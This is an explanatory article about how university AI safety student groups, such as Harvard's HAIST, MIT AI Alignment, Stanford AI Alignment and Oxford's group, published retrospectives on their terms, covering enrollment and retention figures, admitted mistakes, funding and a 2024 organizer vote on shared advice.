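# Public retrospectives by university AI safety groups

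## University AI safety groups and their first public reports, 2021 to mid-2022

An AI safety group is a student-run university organization that introduces people to the risks from advanced AI and helps them start working on those risks. Many early groups grew out of effective altruism clubs or were AI programmes within them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Since 2022, some organizers have published accounts of their finished terms so that organizers elsewhere can copy what worked and avoid what didn't. They post on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared.

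In mid-2022, an organizer counted 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activity, compared with more than 80 EA groups. The number of AI safety groups had risen to about 30 by that November. Kairos, which supports such groups, had 65 organizers from 51 universities in 11 countries in the autumn 2025 round of its Pathfinder fellowship, which gives them money and mentoring. In 2026, Kairos reported that the programme had more than 100 organizers a term. The 2022 figures are for groups and the later ones are for funded organizers, but the growth is still clear.

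### What a group does in a term

Organizers usually start a term with outreach, such as emailing department mailing lists, giving away books and buying people dinner. The Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia, for example, invited students to an interest meeting with dinner on 26 August 2026 and took applications until 6 September for introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy.

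Most groups' programmes centre on an introductory fellowship, a course of weekly small-group sessions on AI safety readings. It usually lasts six to ten weeks and has a facilitator who has read the material before. Most groups based theirs on AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading curriculum that the AI governance researcher Richard Ngo first wrote in January 2021 and that BlueDot Impact, a training organization, later ran. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the 2022 version, participants spent about two and a half hours a week on readings and exercises, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six. They began with the basics of machine learning and the argument that AGI could threaten human survival. Later weeks covered careers and technical proposals such as scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people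 cannot easily check).

In Cambridge, England, the only regular AI safety activity in 2020 was an open discussion of a paper or blog post. Newcomers arrived without the background, felt lost and did not come back, while people who knew the field learned little. The course addressed this by giving beginners a fixed sequence of readings to start with.

Students who want to continue after the fellowship can join a reading group on research papers, practise machine learning together, go on a retreat or take up a research project. Eleven members of the EA group at Imperial College London spent a February 2022 retreat working on entries to a contest about "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned. Oxford's group planned summer projects supervised by local researchers. Organizers often picture these stages as a funnel, with many people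 at the first talk and a few doing research at the end.

Students do nearly all of the groups' work alongside their degrees, though recent graduates worked full-time for the Oxford and Cambridge groups in 2022. Most organizers therefore serve only briefly. In *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, Antonio Azevedo drew on interviews and conversations with EA group organizers for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He found that groups often grow and then decline or stop altogether around a change of leader. By the time students know the subject well enough to lead, they have little time left at university. Quality tends to drop after the handover, and some new leaders cannot access the group's documents. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal, and it concerns EA groups in general, but organizers of AI safety groups describe the same problem. *Lessons learned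 from starting an AI safety university group* reports that organizers at the University of British Columbia struggled to find successors even though they knew they were about to graduate. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an Oxford organizer recalls mostly carrying on the previous year's plan without examining it.

Azevedo advises leaders to start looking for a successor 12 to 18 months before they leave. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* adds an easier step, which is to write down what one would have liked to know at the start. Publishing these notes, rather than keeping them in a private handover document, makes them available to every group, including those that do not exist yet.

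### What counts as a retrospective

A retrospective is a report by organizers on a finished term or year that covers activities, numbers, successes and mistakes. Several other kinds of post are similar. A launch announcement comes out when a group is new and wants members, funders and imitators, so the organizers have little to report and good reason to sound positive. A plan describes a term that has not happened yet. A how-to guide offers general advice but may not say how it worked out at the university it came from.

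Real posts mix these freely. The list of mistakes is probably the best single sign of a retrospective, because announcements and guides may well include attendance figures but seldom include much about what went wrong.

### Reports that came before the groups' own

One of the earliest precedents came from Yale's effective altruism group and did not concern AI. The group had advised others to be selective about whom they admitted to introductory fellowships. Its organizers withdrew that advice in 2021 in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*. They had checked whether the scores were predictive after noticing that a few people who were barely admitted had become some of the most involved members.

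Yale's interviewers had scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities and admitted roughly the top 15. The organizers later ranked the members of each cohort by how involved they had become, from group president down to those who dropped out and never returned. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), with 0 meaning no relation. The values for the four cohorts were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

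Readers objected that Yale could only compare people it had already admitted. One reader pointed out that height barely predicts pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are still right to pick tall people. The organizers replied that the problem was smaller in the two spring rounds, when they had interviewed only 22 people each time and taken most of them. But those cohorts were so small that the 95% confidence interval for spring 2020 ran from −0.67 to 0.66, so the interviews could have worked rather well. The data show that Yale had been recommending a time-consuming procedure without evidence that it worked, which is a good reason to withdraw the recommendation, but they do not show that the scores were useless. The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics followed with its own check, *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted*, and found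 that its scores predicted how fellows performed overall, though not strongly. Oddly, applicants with high marks for open-mindedness and commitment became less engaged. The LSE organizers thought the most likely explanation was the small sample.

The first full report on an AI safety course came from EA Cambridge, which ran AGISF online in the summer of 2021. Its organizer had expected about 50 applications and received about 260. The programme had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, and consisted of seven weeks of discussion followed by an optional four-week project. About 120 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the sessions.

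The report's figures on effects are weaker than its figures on attendance. Participants put their chance of a career in AI safety 10% higher on average after the course than before it, but they gave both estimates in the same survey at the end. EA Cambridge did this because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get in. The "before" figure therefore rests on memory, and people who have just enjoyed a course may remember themselves as less committed than they were. Only 83 of the 168 participants had filled in the survey, and those who lost interest are unlikely to be among them.

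The report was useful to other organizers because it listed many mistakes, most with a proposed fix. One person tried to run nearly everything without a proper team. Open-ended questions on the application form drew answers ranging from a sentence to an essay, so admissions were inconsistent and the programme probably turned away good candidates who wrote briefly. The scheduling tool failed for people outside the British time zone. Participants heard the details of the final project only around week six, and a talk on how research leads to impact came near the end of the project period, too late to influence anyone's choice of project. Some discussion groups thrived, but a few lost all their participants.

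Thomas Woodside wrote an even more candid report on ML Safety Scholars, an online programme that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2022. It paid participants, mostly undergraduates, a $4,500 stipend to study machine learning and its safety problems. More than 450 people applied, just over 100 got in, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Woodside reported that thirteen of the dropouts cited personal, family or health problems, twelve wanted to spend the time on other things, and eight found the work harder or longer than they had expected. Applicants had ticked a box confirming that they had 30 to 40 hours a week free, but many had assumed the figure was exaggerated.

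He also found 19 suspected cases of plagiarism, which surprised him. He partly blamed his own rules. Each week's assignments were due a week after that week ended, so students put off even the lectures and then faced everything at once. Officially, extensions were only for reasons like illness. Students who asked anyway nearly always got one, but he suspects others quit or cheated because they didn't know they could ask. Women were much more likely to drop out than men (odds ratio 5.5, 80% interval 2.6 to 12). He thought he should have followed up more actively with students who were falling behind.

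Forty-four of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was more important, and only one said less important. Every graduate answered, because the final stipend depended on it, but Woodside notes that the sample excludes the 41 people who dropped out. These favourable results should therefore be read with caution. Woodside wrote mainly for whoever would run the programme next, and published in case others could use it.

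Neither programme was a student group. Each drew applicants from many countries and had paid teaching staff or facilitators, and at the Center for AI Safety a project manager worked at least 30 hours a week. A student organizer could use the advice on deadlines and application forms directly, but the completion rates are a poor guide for a campus group with no stipends.

### Harvard's announcement and the case for more groups

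In June 2022 the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) announced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum, three months after it started. It had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. The organizers considered the club a success and wanted other colleges to start similar ones, so they offered their slides, website and email templates to anyone starting one.

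HAIST recruited after a semester of outreach on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future), which included free books, reading groups and weekly dinners. It wrote individually to people already known to be interested in AI safety, and almost all of them joined. Members met on Monday evenings for dinner and discussion, and did the reading during the meeting. One organizer messaged most members before most meetings, and suspected that small things like this, and good food, explained a fair amount of the group's success.

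The career figure is weak evidence of what the group changed, because HAIST admitted people based on whether they were considering a career in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A commenter raised a related problem by asking how things would have gone without the earlier outreach, to which HAIST gave much of the credit.

This was a launch announcement by the definition above, though an unusually informative one. It covered a finished semester, gave practical detail, and discussed the danger that the group might draw students into building AI faster, but it didn't describe any mistakes. An outside source confirms at least the group's growth. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported in March 2023 that the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and a fellowship of roughly 50 others.

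A mid-2022 post on the same forum made the general case for such groups, citing what several had done the previous term. Georgia Tech's EA group, less than a year old, had run the AGISF course for 33 people between February and April. About 15 of them planned to work in AI safety, and about 30 had had no earlier contact with the group. Imperial's weekly paper discussion drew 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing, and the group gave away more than 100 books. At Oxford, about 70 people came to the first talk of a series and about 60 were taking AGISF. Nine universities had run the course that term. The post concluded that groups were fairly easy to start and could reach students whom general EA clubs missed. It added that organizers too busy to lead discussions could spend a couple of hours advertising Cambridge's online course instead.

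Georgia Tech's numbers are the strongest of these because they bear on the claim about new audiences. Thirty out of 33 is hard to dismiss, although some of those students already knew of AI safety from YouTube or LessWrong. The 15 who planned to work in the field are weaker evidence, since stating a plan at the end of a course takes little commitment and it was too early to know how many would follow through after graduating. The examples were also chosen to show that groups can work. A student deciding whether to start a group would have wanted to hear from one that tried and failed, but the post included none.

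### Telling a norm from a habit

Public reporting is a norm among AI safety groups if people expect a report at the end of a term or year, ask for one, and notice when it is missing. Several groups can publish reports every year without such a norm, perhaps because their organizers like writing or want recruits. Of the three conditions, requests are the easiest to find because they leave a trace in comments. Noticing a missing report is the most demanding, since someone must have been waiting for it.

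In the exchanges of 2021 and 2022, a reader of the Yale report asked the organizers to correct their older post because other groups might still be relying on it. One of the first commenters on HAIST's announcement hoped the group would share its resources and what it learned, to make it easier for others to start groups. HAIST and its MIT counterpart published a fuller report late in 2022, and organizers at Stanford and Oxford also posted about their groups that year.

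Mostly, though, readers were grateful. They thanked Yale for publishing negative results, and one called postmortems like Woodside's "really useful". People tend to give thanks like this for a favour, and less often for something they think they are owed. Nobody in these discussions complained that another group had not published a report. When no report is expected, silence is also very hard to interpret. Among the 16 groups in the mid-2022 count, one that had collapsed would have looked the same from outside as one that was too busy to write.

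## The Harvard and MIT report of late 2022

In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), organizers of Harvard's HAIST and its sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), described six mistakes. HAIST's organizers had described none when they announced the group in June 2022. They and the MAIA organizers hoped the update would help other groups that existed or might soon. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the post to 2 December 2022 and lists seven authors, including Xander Davies, who founded HAIST, and Sam Marks, who organized the introductory fellowship. *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary 28th Nov 4th Dec 22* (2022) includes an eighth name, Oam Patel, who ran the groups' research programme.

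### Numbers for the term

At the start of the autumn there was one group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students, who met weekly to read alignment papers. Three months later the organizers reported these figures:

| Activity | People |
|---|---|
| Introductory fellowship | Over 230 applied, about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups, about 60 were still attending |
| Two AI governance fellowships | 15 started, 14 were continuing |
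| Research fellowship | 20 undergraduate and graduate students, with mentors |
| Reading group on the science of deep learning | Around 8 active participants |
| Two retreats | 85 different people |
| Organizing | Over a dozen people, each giving more than 10 hours a week |

About 46% of those who enrolled in the introductory fellowship were therefore still coming. The organizers didn't say how often someone had to attend to count as still coming. They also thought attendance had held up much worse at MIT but gave a single figure for both universities, so readers can't work out the rate at Harvard.

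The 85 people at the retreats included students, facilitators, mentors, and guests from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The organizers judged the retreats unusually effective because several people at each said they were now much more likely to go into alignment or a related field. This is fairly weak evidence, since people often feel this way after a weekend with researchers they admire, and the organizers did not give exact numbers.

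The growth itself is harder to doubt. It also came before the surge of public interest in AI that followed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the same week the report came out.

### What the organizers credited

The organizers attributed much of the growth to recruitment. They advertised through the mailing lists, course sites and Slack channels of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected members to message their friends directly. Davies worked hard on the wording of emails and adapted them to different audiences. The groups presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that was also important, as in *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*. The organizers thought other groups should copy this pitch, though some organizers elsewhere later disagreed.

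The groups received more than 230 applications, so their recruitment as a whole seems to have worked. It is hard to tell how much the technical pitch contributed, because students also received messages from friends and well-written emails, and both universities have an unusual number of strong mathematics students. Davies was already writing different emails for different mailing lists, so the groups could have tried a technical pitch on some lists and an ethical one on others, and compared the responses.

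The organizers also credited HAIST's office, where members worked, socialized and held nearly all their meetings. They believed many conversations between members and new fellows would not have happened without it. Open Philanthropy had recommended $250,000 to rent and refurbish the space for one year.

All but one of the facilitators had done research on their reading group's topic, and most were PhD students. The organizers thought this improved the discussions and made the programme more credible to students. They had confirmed most of the facilitators over the summer.

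The organizers based the fellowship's content on AGISF but extended it from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings, which included time to read. If a reading didn't work well in sections that met early in the week, they tried to find a clearer one before the later sections met. They sometimes deliberately gave different sections different readings.

These small experiments were the term's best chance to isolate a cause, because the sections had much else in common. The organizers concluded that better readings helped to keep people engaged, but they published no results. With only 13 sections, they would also have struggled to separate the effect of a good reading from that of a good facilitator. Davies, who posts as Xander123, later shared the resulting curriculum with other groups as an "AGISF adaptation for in-person groups".

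### Six mistakes

The organizers' biggest worry was that students at MIT dropped out at a much higher rate. The summary at the top of their post suggested only one cause, that the MIT programme had perhaps started too late in the semester. Further down they offered four: the late start, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends taking part together, and an MIT-specific dislike of reading groups. They said they were still working out the reasons.

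Comparing Harvard with MIT cannot show which cause mattered, because the two differed in all these ways at once. MAIA had also neglected advanced meetings for its keenest members until late in the term, which the organizers thought had kept a strong community from forming. They planned to address every suspected cause the following semester. This makes sense if the aim is to keep students, but better attendance in the spring would not have shown which change had helped. Evidence from within MIT would have been more useful, but the organizers did not report checking whether students who joined with friends stayed longer than those who came alone, or asking students why they left.

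They also counted the lack of an MIT office as a mistake. MAIA's meetings moved between classrooms, while HAIST's office made meetings easy to run and gave them a professional feel.

The organizers also spent too much time on beginners. They had planned to do more machine-learning training and research, but received more strong applications than expected and put most of their effort into the fellowship. As a result, experienced members had too little to do. This explanation is more convincing than the ones for MIT, since organizers can observe how they spent their own time. It's less clear that members would have used a fuller programme, because one of the organizers wrote in the comments that most full members had been too busy for the research fellowship.

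That fellowship was on the list of mistakes. The organizers planned it late and launched it in late October. Most of the students had not done much research by December, probably because they had had little more than a month. Some research was going on by the following March, when The Harvard Crimson described HAIST projects on detecting anomalous behaviour in AI systems and locating the parts of a system responsible for a given behaviour.

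The organizers also thought the introductory fellowship took too long to reach technical material. Many fellows named recent work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as their favourite part, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. The organizers wanted to move such material earlier. They may well have been right, but the fellows who praised it had stayed until week seven, and they probably liked technical work more than the average fellow who left. The order of the readings doesn't explain why the others left.

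The last mistake was poor task management. Organizers did not always know who was doing what, which led to duplicated work and stress.

### Questions from other universities

An organizer who had helped start an AI safety group at the University of Southern California that semester replied with a long list of questions. The group wanted its own research programme but had nobody as experienced as Harvard's and MIT's PhD students. The organizer asked whether its students should lead projects anyway, perhaps with an hour a week from a senior researcher.

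In a long reply, one of the Harvard and MIT organizers estimated that the research fellowship had six to ten projects with one to three students each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer said most of the value lay in learning skills, and had even told students that some of the projects offered would probably not be useful for alignment.

The advice was to teach machine learning instead of running a research programme if USC could not find mentors. Students would not get far with projects they had thought up themselves, and a badly supervised project could put them off AI safety altogether. Machine-learning training was almost as valuable and much easier to do well. But an hour a week from a mentor would be plenty, so a research programme was easier to start than the Harvard and MIT fellowship might suggest.

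This is good practical advice that the original post did not contain. But it is one person's judgement, made about a month into a programme that had published no results, so USC would have been wise to treat it as an informed guess.

The exchange also helped the Harvard and MIT side. USC had combined AGISF with material from ML Safety Scholars, the Center for AI Safety's summer course. The USC organizer had the impression that students preferred the ML Safety Scholars material, especially the coding assignments. The Harvard and MIT organizer admitted they had not considered this curriculum and probably should have.

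The reply also complicates the plan to teach technical material earlier. Advertising a course on AI attracts people who are excited about AI but don't care much about safety, and the organizer thought many applicants to the research programme had been like this. An advantage of AGISF was that it began with several weeks on safety, so these people could leave before the technical part. On this view, some of the early departures were desirable. Moving interpretability to week two might keep more students, including more who would go on to make AI more capable without making it safer. The 46% figure doesn't distinguish between a future safety researcher who got bored and someone who only wanted to learn machine learning.

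A commenter from Stanford congratulated the organizers but thought that 10 people per group (130 people in 13 groups) seemed like a lot and might have contributed to the dropout rate. Groups in AGISF's own course were about half that size. By December, though, about 60 people remained, or fewer than five per group if no groups had merged. Starting with 10 could therefore be a reasonable way to end up with a good discussion group if half the members would leave anyway, but not if they left because the groups were too large. The report's figures are consistent with both explanations.

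The Stanford commenter also wondered whether the retreats were too large for people to get to know one another, and whether the governance fellowships had kept 14 of 15 people because they were already interested in governance. The second suspicion seems likely to be at least partly right. But the governance groups were also smaller, with seven or eight people each if the 15 covers both groups, so it is impossible to tell from their retention whether group size or prior interest mattered more.

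Nobody answered the Stanford questions in the thread. Still, Stanford's organizers intended to copy some of what Harvard and MIT had done, and USC's organizer was using the report to plan the next term. Both were asking for more detail from groups that had already reported. Their requests are weaker evidence that organizers expected reports from one another than a request to a group that had not reported would be.

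### Whether other groups could copy it

Davies, Marks and colleagues acknowledged that smaller groups would not have their capacity, and added that it had been important to make one or two core programmes great before expanding much. HAIST had roughly followed this advice, spending the spring on a single weekly meeting. MAIA was newer and ran its introductory programme before it had a settled core of members, which is another possible reason for its higher dropout rate.

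As a rough estimate, a dozen organizers working 10 hours a week would put in 120 hours. Open Philanthropy has used $25 to $32 an hour as a reference rate for student organizers in the United States. At that rate, their work would cost $3,000 to $3,840 a week, or about $39,000 to $50,000 over a 13-week term. The true figure was higher, because there were more than a dozen organizers and several gave the groups nearly all their working time. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, one of the two people who organized the retreats, had separate funding. Open Philanthropy's *Kuhan Jeyapragasan University Group Organizing* describes a $250,000 grant for him to support effective altruism groups at several American universities, including by paying their organizers.

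Any group can easily write to students individually, recruit facilitators over the summer, print the readings and put the most popular material early. Few groups can fill 13 sections with facilitators who have done relevant research, or rent an office near campus. The report does not show how well the easier practices work without the office and the PhD students, so a small group that copies them may get much less out of them.

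The post was also partly a recruitment notice. The organizers asked for research mentors and retreat guests, invited applications to a January bootcamp, and twice mentioned that the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) was hiring. CBAI, a new organization that supported both groups, announced itself on the same day, and two of its four founders, Davies and Trevor Levin, co-wrote the report. They had reason to make the groups look like a good place to work. Some of the admitted mistakes, such as the lack of an MIT office, could also support a case for more funding. But admitting to poor task management is unlikely to attract staff, and the list of mistakes seems mostly sincere.

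Considerable funding followed. Open Philanthropy gave CBAI $143,751 to rent an office for MAIA and recommended $151,678 to lease HAIST's office. It also gave $387,741 for outreach and courses, including support for both groups, and recommended $284,629 for machine-learning bootcamps and a student research programme. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, records $550,000 for teaching and outreach at Harvard in November 2023 in *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023). It also lists $612,470 for MAIA's running costs and office in December 2023, and $1.17 million for the two groups' operating costs in October 2024.

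These grants come to about $3.3 million, though part of the bootcamp money was for Berkeley. There's no good reason to think the report led to the grants. Open Philanthropy had paid for HAIST's office before the report existed and had sent guests to the retreats, so it could judge the groups for itself. A little of the later money was for organizers more widely, including $78,000 for a workshop described in Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Research and Governance Workshop 2024*. MIT AI Alignment says it still runs the retreats with the Harvard group every semester.

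### An attempt to price a student group

The organizers did not estimate the groups' cost-effectiveness. In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did so for a hypothetical group in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. It modelled an expensive group at a top university, "similar to HAIST, MAIA, or SAIA" (SAIA is Stanford AI Alignment). CAIS estimated that, with a budget of $350,000, such a group would produce a benefit of 50 quality-adjusted research years, or about 140 per $1 million.

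One quality-adjusted research year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. CAIS counted a professor's hour as ten scientist hours and an hour from a PhD student or an engineer as a tenth of one. Research done a year later counted for 20% less. For each participant, the model multiplied such weights together, allowed for the chance that the person would leave AI, and added up the result over 60 years. CAIS measured the programme's benefit as the difference between the totals with and without it.

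CAIS illustrated the method with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, their research would not be relevant to safety. The gain per student is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, or 11.6 for all 10 students and 58 per $1 million. This version leaves out the discount for later research.

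CAIS's estimate for the student group began at 180 research years, rose to 980 when CAIS included participants' ability and the relevance of their research, and fell to 50 after adjustments for time, productivity and leaving the field. The same method gave 19 research years per $1 million for ML Safety Scholars and 340 for undergraduate research stipends. The ranking also depended on the discount rate. Student groups include PhD students, who start producing research sooner, so the group ranked first among the student programmes at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

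CAIS took its inputs from its own staff and from surveys of people who run such programmes, and described most of the inputs as guesses made after "a short moment of thought". It noted that the result could differ by a factor of a thousand between two plausible views about which research is relevant. The group was a composite of several real ones. One commenter asked which inputs came from evidence such as feedback surveys and which came from CAIS's own views.

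The 140 is therefore based on guesses and doesn't measure what HAIST or MAIA achieved. To replace the guesses, CAIS would have needed to know what a term cost, how many participants were PhD students, how many later became researchers, and what they would have worked on otherwise. The Harvard and MIT report gave none of this information. The groups' organizers could have added up the budget and counted the PhD students that December, but the participants' careers would take years to observe.

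## Stanford and Oxford revise their advice, and thirteen groups pool theirs

Organizers at Stanford were borrowing from Harvard before the Harvard and MIT report came out. In the summer of 2022, Gabriel Mukobi set out his plans for a new group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), in *The Tree of Life*. He had taken many of the ideas from Davies at Harvard and Michael Chen of Georgia Tech's effective altruism group, and he credited them both with "the parts that work".

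### Stanford's plan

This was a plan rather than a retrospective, but Mukobi had some experience to go on. Stanford's EA club had run several AI events that spring, and cold emails advertising a speaker on AI alignment had brought new people to its Monday dinners. Some of these newcomers had heard of the club's introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. Some existing members, on the other hand, felt that the club had become all about AI. A separate group could help with both problems.

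Mukobi drew the group as a tree with four parts. The soil was a large pool of students, whom SAIA would reach through mass emails and short talks in lectures and invite to an introductory session with free food and books. The session would be held early in the term, before their schedules filled up. The roots were reading groups, usually on AGISF, where students could find out whether the field suited them. Mukobi expected many to leave at this point and didn't mind, but he didn't want to lose good people because they were bored or had forgotten the reading. So organizers would send reminders a day or two before each meeting, and participants would write a question in a shared spreadsheet when they finished the reading.

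Students who completed the reading group and seemed promising would become core members, the trunk of the tree. SAIA would try to keep nearly all of them through regular one-to-one meetings and a weekly session where members worked side by side and told the group what they planned to get done. The branches were former members and other professionals, who would return as mentors and guests.

Mukobi estimated that an organizer with 10 hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight people (4 hours), hold five half-hour individual meetings (2.5 hours) and run one event (3.5 hours). Four organizers could support 64 fellows and 20 core members. The estimate looks optimistic because it leaves no time for preparation, reminders or booking rooms. At this rate, 12 organizers could support 192 fellows. The dozen or more organizers at Harvard and MIT that autumn had about 130, though they were also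 running an office and two retreats.

He said his confidence in the plan was moderate because other groups had tested only parts of it. He promised to update readers over the next year.

In June 2023 he added a note at the top saying that SAIA had finished its first academic year, which he thought had been quite successful, but had "diverged significantly" from some of the plans. He invited readers to message him for more information, but didn't say which parts the group had dropped, so organizers copying the plan could tell only that some of it was out of date.

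Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) does not seem to have published a report on that year or any later one. Its Effective Altruism Forum page has a mission statement but no results. Mukobi had said that SAIA would mainly measure its success by how many students moved into alignment work because of the group. Even a rough guess at that number would have been very useful to other organizers.

The best public account of the year is Nitasha Tiku's article for the Washington Post, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku reports that 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory and intermediate discussions. Completions are a better measure than sign-ups, but we can't calculate a retention rate without knowing how many students started. She also reports two details that are not in the plan. Students could take the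 seminar for course credit, and SAIA had stopped giving away the book *Superintelligence* after an old message about race and intelligence by its author, Nick Bostrom, caused an uproar.

Tiku also quoted Mukobi's plan to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", which Mukobi had presented as a temporary precaution while the group built a reputation. Organizers who see a candid plan quoted like this in a national newspaper have a reason to keep the next one private. The article probably doesn't explain Stanford's silence, though, since Mukobi was already asking readers to email him a few weeks before it appeared.

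### Oxford's withdrawn document

Oxford's organizers founded their group in January 2022 and published *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*, a short summary of a longer public document, that September. By then, between 24 and 73 people had come to each of nine talks. According to surveys, an average of 69% of attendees had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Sixty-five people had signed up for AGISF, in 11 cohorts of about six. The summary has no figure for how many finished.

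The organizers were also pleased with their "Labs", research projects that students carried out with an expert supervisor. These took about an hour a week of the supervisor's time, which matters if mentors are scarce. That summer, at least two people who had first heard of AI safety at the group's spring events attended MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research. Though the number is small, this may be the best evidence in the post that the group changed what anyone did, because attending a bootcamp takes much more commitment than signing up for a reading group.

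They thought launching inside a student AI society instead of an effective altruism (EA) club had helped. They said this reached a much larger technical audience than earlier outreach to people interested in EA, though they gave no figures for that outreach. They also acknowledged that an audience of AI enthusiasts had less diverse views.

The organizers later added a notice saying that they no longer endorsed everything in the post and their objectives and thinking had changed significantly. They had also made the full document private. When a reader pointed out that the link didn't work, one organizer confirmed that this was deliberate and offered to answer questions by email.

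There is a reasonable case for withdrawing advice like this. New groups copy older ones quickly, as Stanford's plan shows, and few readers check later whether the writers have changed their minds. People who receive a direct link to a document may never see a warning on the post that introduced it. If the organizers had come to think some of their advice was harmful, leaving it up would have led more groups to follow it.

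But readers can no longer see how the Labs worked in detail or what evidence supported the recommendations. They also never learned why the organizers changed their minds, which might have been more useful than the original advice. The organizers left one clue in an early footnote, where they were already reconsidering their aim of getting more and better technical people into safety research. The five main takeaways are still public, but nobody outside the group can tell which of them the organizers rejected.

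Unless the document contained private information, it would probably have been better to leave it up, mark the rejected parts and explain each in a sentence. Yale's EA organizers did something similar when they withdrew their advice on admissions and published the data that had changed their minds. Offering to answer emails is a poor substitute at a student group, because the people who remember the answers soon graduate.

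### A later view from Oxford

In early 2025, a later organizer of the Oxford group described a year of running it. The group was still part of the AI society and still offered AGISF reading groups, Labs, and talks followed by socials. Students in the Labs spent about five hours a week on a project for eight weeks. The organizer had kept the previous year's plan partly because that was easier than making a new one, and partly because they felt smarter people had already worked out what to do. They came to think this was a mistake, because few approaches had been tried and a very different one might have worked better.

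The founders had noticed in 2022 that much of the value of their talks came from the friendly socials afterwards. The later organizer found talks stressful to arrange and discovered that the keenest members were very happy to come to socials without a talk. Two or three talks at the start of the year would have been enough. The group collected feedback and attendance figures, as many retrospectives advise, but nobody had decided in advance what result would make them cut an activity, so the talks continued.

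The organizer also regretted trying to appeal to philosophers, economists, social scientists and engineers at once, which meant serving none of them well. The group also had trouble finding leaders. The organizer had taken over largely because nobody else seemed willing. The group had set out to attract people who liked technical research, and its members found research more interesting and higher-status than organizing. The next handover went well, but the organizer put this down to luck.

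One smaller tip was to make a reasonable estimate of how long something will take, then double or triple it. On this advice, Mukobi's 10-hour week would become 20 or 30 hours.

This is one organizer's recollection, without figures, and the organizer warned that colleagues who had not seen the post might disagree completely. But it is more believable than most praise of a group's methods, because the organizer had little to gain from it. Unusually, the post followed a community-building team's request for someone to write one, though the team wanted a volunteer and was not asking for a report it thought Oxford owed.

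### Separate reports and a vote

By 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups, and some organizers had begun to worry about knowledge cascades, in which many groups adopt a practice because others did. If Stanford copies a practice that Harvard recommends, and a third group copies Stanford, a newcomer sees three groups in agreement but has evidence from only one.

The organizers who set out to pool advice that year worked in three stages:

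1. In June, 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities met online. They considered writing a guide together but decided that each university should first write its own retrospective.
2. Over the next two months, they asked organizers at 11 universities for about two pages each on their aims, structure, advertising, activities and funding. Seven universities delivered.
3. In August, they turned the main points of these documents into 21 claims. About 15 organizers voted on them at OASIS, a recurring workshop for people who run AI safety groups, and then discussed eight of the claims.

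Thirteen groups took part in at least one stage. These were some of the votes, with half votes presumably coming from people who were torn:

| Claim | For | Against | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including being somewhat "doomy" | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Introductory fellowships should be selective, for example accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 | 5 |
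| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 | All |
| Introductory fellowships should include hands-on work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Research projects are generally a good activity after the introductory fellowship | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| It is fine to hold socials jointly with the university's EA club | 3.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The written guide sometimes differs from these votes. Its compilers listed two ideas as recommendations, both marked "uncertain", that organizers had voted against: selecting for talent over motivation (9 to 3) and hands-on work (7 to 2.5). Someone who reads only the headings could come away with the opposite of what most voters thought. The compilers warned that everything in the guide was a rough early guess.

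### What the votes measure

The votes measure only what organizers believed had worked. The suggested questions for the seven retrospectives covered which activities had gone well and which had flopped, but not attendance, retention or members' later careers, so nobody could check, for example, whether selective groups kept more of their members than open ones.

This matters most for selection, because it means turning students away. Organizers favoured being selective by 9 to 2, and most wanted to select for motivation. They also liked application forms that take at least 15 minutes, to put off people who are not very interested. But motivation may be hard to judge from an application. In the London School of Economics' small sample, high marks for commitment went with less engagement. Harvard and MIT enrolled more than half of their applicants in 2022, so their growth isn't an example of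 strict selection. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* later advised a different approach, which is to look for talented people once they are in the fellowship.

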